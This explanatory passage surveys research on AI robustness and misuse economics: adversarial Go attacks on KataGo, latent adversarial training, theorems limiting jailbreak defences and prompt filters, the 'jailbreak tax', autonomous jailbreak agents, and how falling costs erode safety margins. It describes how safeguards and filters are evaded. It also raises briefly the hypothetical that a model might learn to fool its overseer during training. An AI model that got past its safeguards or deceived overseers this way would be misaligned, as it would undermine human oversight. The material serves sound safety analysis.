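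In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During training, the attacker could query KataGo's network freely but could not see its weights. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

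An earlier version of the attack took far less compute, just 0.13% of the amount used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, which hardly affected KataGo's strength. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness in how KataGo judged large groups of stones.

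Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of its games to the attack when it examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The weakness also remained after adversarial training against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of further defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence.

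Training KataGo would have taken a single graphics processor more than 15,000 days. The attack used 14% as much computation, or roughly 2,100 days, which would cost about $50,000 at $1 an hour. That would deter someone who wanted to win one online game. But as with a universal jailbreak, the main expense was in finding the strategy, and human experts later learned to play it by hand.

These results are strong evidence that great ability, even in a game against opponents, doesn't produce worst-case robustness. They are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to attack a hosted chatbot, because the attacker in these experiments could practise against KataGo without limit and nobody was watching for suspicious play.

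### Searching for failures inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training can only correct failures that someone can trigger. Suppose a model would misbehave after reading a message with a genuine digital signature from a head of state. Testers can't forge the signature, so they can't produce the dangerous input. If they train the model on bad forgeries instead, it might only learn to recognize forgeries and still misbehave when the signature is real.

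Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, discussed a way round this in 2019. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the dangerous input, for example as "a message whose signature the model has verified", rather than produce it. An overseer then inspects the model and estimates how likely it would be to misbehave in that situation, and training lowers the estimate. The proposal requires tools that can reveal what a model would do in a situation nobody can create. It also relies on the overseer's estimate, and the model might learn to fool the overseer during training.

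Latent adversarial training partly implements this idea. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The developer searches for small changes to these activations that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The developer doesn't need to find text that would produce the changed activations.

In principle, this could lead to a guarantee. Let h(x) be the activations that input x produces, and let G(z) be the harm that follows from activations z. If a set Z contains h(x) for every allowed input x, then

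max H(x) over all inputs in X ≤ max G(z) over all activations in Z.

A model that is safe for every activation in Z is therefore safe for every allowed text. But Z also contains activations that no text produces, so being safe on all of Z is more than safety requires. Some of these extra activations might make a harmless request look harmful to the model, or a harmful one look harmless, and training against them could make the model refuse too much. In practice, developers search only near the activations of their training examples and can miss failures even there, so the method is a stronger form of adversarial training but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

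Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2024 that the method made language models more resistant to jailbreaks than a strong earlier form of adversarial training, while using a small fraction of the computation. It also helped to remove backdoors when the developer didn't know the trigger, a case where ordinary safety training often fails. These results mainly support the goal of raising the cost of misuse, because developers can reach a given level of protection with less computation. They matter for worst-case robustness because developers may be able to correct some failures without first finding the inputs that cause them.

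### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems set limits on what any defence of a certain kind can achieve. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. Their main theorem assumes that

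- the badly behaved part has some weight α in the mixture, however small;
- its average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt;
- its text differs from the other part's text by more than β per sentence on average, measured by KL divergence, however long the text already is.

Then for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

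(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

The theorem shows that a prompt can make the whole model behave almost as badly as its worst part, but not that a prompt can produce any particular bad answer with near certainty.

Training that makes bad behaviour rarer provides little protection under these assumptions, because α appears only inside a logarithm. With α at two in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the badly behaved part another 500 million times rarer would add only two sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and using the best would add less than one.

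Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2, an open-weight model family. They could not extract a badly behaved part from a real model, so they used a copy they had trained to behave badly. A prompt of about three sentences was enough to turn the 13-billion-parameter chat model towards the bad behaviour they tested, which roughly agreed with their formula. They also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would raise β and shorten the prompt needed, but they left this as a conjecture.

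The theorem rules out perfect prevention by any training that leaves some of the badly behaved part in place, but attacks could still be made very difficult. A short prompt can be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. Wolf and colleagues found their prompts with little effort, but they had a badly behaved copy of the model to help them. The theorem sets no limit on how hard it would be to find such prompts for a hosted model that an attacker can't copy. It also doesn't cover defenses outside the model, such as separate filters or account bans.

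*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that read prompts before they reach a language model. It shows that for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell apart from harmless ones if the filter is much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings. The result assumes that cryptographers can make time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time, and that harmless users write a wide enough variety of prompts.

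For those models, the theorem rules out perfect prevention. It also implies that a weak filter on its own would make an attack almost no harder, because the harmful prompts are easy to produce and any user can send them. But Ball and colleagues prove this only for models they construct for the purpose, and they don't prove that any deployed model behaves this way.

Experiments by Ball and colleagues suggest that the difference in computing power also matters in practice. One small open-weight filter let through 34% of a standard set of jailbreak prompts, and as many as 88% after they adapted the prompts to exploit its limited computing power. This shows that one particular filter was weak, a much narrower result than the theorem's claim about every fast filter.

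The theorem doesn't apply if the developer gives the filter as much computing power as the model or lets it see the model's internal workings. Anthropic's linear probe reads those internal workings with almost no extra computation, so the theorem doesn't rule out monitoring that takes little compute. The theorem does create a problem for outside auditors who can only send prompts and read answers, and Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.

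Filters that check the model's answer have an advantage, because a harmful answer must eventually contain something harmful. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can fail too, even with more computing power than the model, but only when the harm is very hard to recognize. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Instructions for a known weapon are easier to recognize, so the result doesn't rule out output filters that make ordinary misuse harder. It is more worrying for alignment, where an overseer may have to approve plans whose harm would become clear only years later.

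## How growing AI capability changes the price and payoff of misuse

A developer who cannot prove that a model is safe on every input relies on attacks requiring more money and effort than they are worth. As AI improves, breaking a model becomes more valuable to attackers, and they can use capable models to do much of the work. A safeguard that deters attackers this year may therefore be too weak next year.

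### What attackers get from a jailbroken model

The payoff from a jailbreak depends on how good the model's answers remain once an attacker has got past its safeguards. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbroke them. They call the share of accuracy that the attacker loses the jailbreak tax. If an unrestricted model gets a share B of the questions right, and the jailbroken model gets a share J right when it answers at all, the tax is

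(B − J)/B.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, and it reached 92%. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 94% of school maths problems, but only about 8% after one of the jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest tax was 26%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy hardly at all, and a jailbreak's success rate gave little indication of its tax. The largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, which suggested that the tax would continue to limit the misuse of more capable models.

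*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

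Some of the difference between the studies comes from their methods. Zhu and colleagues used different jailbreaks, and for each one they tried ten ways of asking the questions and counted the best result, as a careful attacker would. But they used the same procedure for all five Claude models, so it can't explain why the stronger ones lost less. Longer reasoning may explain part of it, since only Opus 4.6 had that setting.

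The average jailbreak tax also matters less to an attacker than the tax of the jailbreaks that work. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but AISI's automated technique got between 92% and 100% of the exchanges past the classifier on 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. It lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 on the harmless tests by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

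Jailbreaks may still reduce performance substantially on long tasks. In a small pilot with an agent based on Opus 4.6, they lowered it by an average of 40%. One possible reason is that errors compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will finish about 60% of its tasks. A 7.7% loss of accuracy at each step reduces that to 27%, while a 2% loss reduces it to 49%. The study covered one developer's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, so the figures for real misuse could differ.

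If the tax falls as models improve, the attacker's payoff grows faster than the model's usefulness. Suppose a successful fraud is worth $2 with the full abilities of an older model and $4 with those of a newer one, and that its value falls in proportion to lost accuracy. With a tax of 33.1% on the older model and 7.7% on the newer one, the fraudster's payoff rises from $1.34 to $3.69, a 2.8-fold increase, although the newer model is only twice as useful.

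### What models can do without safeguards

AI can already help people without expertise do dangerous work. In an AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group using models would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, so this result overstates how much closer a novice would be to causing harm.

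In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This matters for the goal of raising the cost of misuse because higher costs are least likely to stop well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's assessment of its models' hacking ability rose a level in about seven months. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes that model as the first OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability, which it did as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the next level up.

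Outside testers also saw rapid progress. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own, but sees this as the continuation of a long trend. It points to researchers who predicted in early 2025, roughly correctly, that the best score on a coding test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Coding scores are only indirect evidence about hacking ability. If the Forum is right, developers can plan for rising payoffs from misuse, whereas a sudden jump could make a safeguard inadequate before they can strengthen it.

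### Agents in place of expert hours

Finding a jailbreak has mostly required skilled people, who are scarce and expensive and may refuse to help a criminal. AI agents could remove all three obstacles. UK AISI needed seven hours of expert work to break one well-defended system. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $700. At the advertised prices UK AISI used for its cyber tests, $700 would buy 8 long agent runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, or almost 600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The attacker needs only one run to succeed, even though most might fail.

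In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine widely used models without further supervision. They used 70 harmful requests and report an overall success rate of 97.14%. This equals 68 out of 70, so the figure may count a request as answered if any of the 36 attacker-target pairings succeeded. If so, it shows that unsupervised agents could get at least one model to answer almost any of these requests, but not that they could break a particular well-defended model.

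Agents may also be far more efficient than people. *AIRTBench*, a 2025 test by Dawson and colleagues, contains 70 challenges in attacking AI systems. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), frontier models solved up to 61% of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult ones. An attacker who saved that much on finding jailbreaks would still have to pay for accounts and usage, so the total cost of misuse would fall by less.

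Developers can use the same agents to find weaknesses before release, and can patch what they find. They also have more computing power than most attackers and don't risk account bans. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the developers missed or failed to fix.

### Stronger attackers against stronger targets

If attackers and their targets both improve, the outcome depends partly on which improves faster. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safeguards so that they would not refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

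The average success rate rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score. For a given target, the results roughly followed

L(success) = 1.73 × [L(attacker's score) − L(target's score)] − 0.79,

where L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 come from the median trend, and individual targets varied around it. An attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. The table gives the formula's predictions for other pairs.

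| Attacker's score | Success against a target scoring 80% | Success against a target scoring 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (the best attacker tested) | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 31% | 3% |
| 89.8% (the score assumed for a human expert) | 64% | 11% |
| 95% | 87% | 31% |

A model that stays in service becomes easier to attack as better attackers appear. But people become less effective at attacking newer models, so tests by human experts may underestimate how vulnerable those models are to a capable AI agent. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone publishes a much stronger open-weight model.

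The evidence that an attacker's ability affects success rates is stronger than the evidence that a target's ability does. Every attacker faced the same targets, so better attackers explain the higher success rates fairly directly. The targets, however, differed in safety training as well as ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their ability scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the relationship between ability and vulnerability. AISI found almost no such relationship when people attacked frontier models.

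An attacking model's success was most closely related to its scores in social science subjects such as psychology, and less closely to its scores in science and engineering. Persuasiveness may be part of the explanation, although a multiple-choice test doesn't measure it directly. Developers that test only for dangerous technical knowledge could miss a model's ability to attack other models.

### Falling prices for the same capability

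Estimates of how fast the price of inference (running a trained model) is falling differ widely. UK AISI's comparisons of models with similar results on short cyber tasks show why. These comparisons count costs only for tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Earlier closed model | Later open-weight model | Months between releases | Closed model's cost per task | Open-weight model's cost per task |
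|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

If the first pair reflected a steady trend, the price of a given capability would fall about 15-fold a year. The second pair implies a fall of about 9,000-fold a year, which is unlikely to continue. Two pairs can't establish a trend, and advertised prices reflect what companies choose to charge as well as what a model costs to run. The cheaper model may also fail on harder work. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older, mid-range Claude model in a simulated attack on a company network.

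Prices for the best available models have been steadier. A long run cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. An attacker who always needs the best model may therefore save little by waiting, but one who needs only a fixed level of ability can wait for it to become cheap.

Better software around a model also lowers the price of misuse. After AISI improved the tools and instructions around a model, the model needed only 13% as many tokens to reach the same success rate on AISI's cyber tasks. At a constant price per token, this alone would cut the cost of those tasks by 87%.

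### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 today and would earn the attacker $1,000, so the developer has a tenfold safety margin. Each year the payoff doubles and the price of the attack halves. After t years the margin is

10 × (1/2)^t / 2^t = 10/4^t.

| Months from now | Price of the attack | Payoff | Price divided by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
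| 6 | $7,071 | $1,414 | 5 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $2,000 | 2.5 |
| 18 | $3,536 | $2,828 | 1.25 |
| 20 | $3,150 | $3,175 | 0.99 |

The attack becomes profitable after about 20 months. Starting with a hundredfold margin instead of a tenfold one would only double that time, to 40 months, because the margin shrinks by the same factor every year. If the price fell tenfold each year instead of halving, the original tenfold margin would last nine months.

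When a group doesn't care about profit, the developer needs to compare the price of an attack with the group's budget. If the attack costs ten times what the group can spend, and the price halves every year, the group can afford it after 40 months. A larger budget or a free jailbreak would shorten that time.

A developer can restore the margin by making the attack harder. In this example, the work an attack takes would have to quadruple every year. AISI found a fortyfold rise in the expert time needed for an attack between two systems released six months apart, which suggests this is possible, but nobody knows how often a developer could repeat such an improvement.

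The payoff doesn't have to keep rising either. If companies fix the software flaws that a model can find, the same hacking ability earns criminals less. If the payoff stayed constant and the price halved every year, the tenfold margin would last 40 months.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker doesn't need to break a hosted model if an open-weight model can do the same work. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI first found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models on average. Since January 2026, it has put the lag at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025.

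UK AISI found that open-weight models lag closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

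These measurements are more consistent on the size of the lag than on whether it is shrinking. The lag could also lengthen if open-weight developers can't match the large gains of April 2026. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards blocked none of the testers' requests for help with these tasks.

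For attackers who can use open-weight models, a hosted model's safeguards can prevent misuse of a capability only until an open-weight model has the same capability. In the example above, the safety margin lasts 20 months, but if an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the safeguards prevent misuse for only those six. Making the hosted model ten times harder to jailbreak would not extend that period, because stronger safeguards help only when attackers would otherwise break the hosted model before an alternative appears.

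AISI's figures cover only hacking, and the lag of open-weight models may be longer or shorter in biology. Developers of open-weight models may be able to lengthen the lag by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills without damaging useful ones, but says it is unclear how well it works in practice.

### The adaptation buffer

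Temporary protection is still valuable if people use the time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. The cost of developing a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some of them won't protect it. Safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay harmful uses from becoming cheap and easily available.

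In cybersecurity, defenders can use the buffer to repair software. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for them to use frontier models to find software flaws, and to patch those flaws before attackers can exploit them. It also calls for general-purpose patches to be open source so that other organizations can use them.

A few extra months can make a large difference. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 41% are left after four months and 21% after seven, so the three extra months roughly halve the number that attackers can use. Extra time helps less where preparation takes years, as with replacing old hospital equipment or building vaccine production capacity.

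### What stronger safeguards cost

Developers can lengthen the buffer by checking more conversations, refusing more requests or restricting access, but each of these measures burdens honest users or the developer. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models, a safeguard that adds 1% to computing costs takes $10 million a year, and one that adds 23.7%, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, takes $237 million. A service with 100 million queries a day that wrongly refuses one in 2,000 would turn away 50,000 legitimate queries daily.

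OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber features, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that it plans to give more users access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

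Restricted access makes misuse harder because an attacker must first pass the developer's checks or take over an approved user's account. It also gives approved defenders a head start. But CSIS wants organizations to find and patch their own flaws, and restricted access excludes most of those organizations. Suppose broad access would let defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, while a small group of testers could fix only 5%. After six months, 26% of the flaws would remain with broad access and 74% with restricted access. A developer that admits too few defenders may delay attackers without making their targets much safer.
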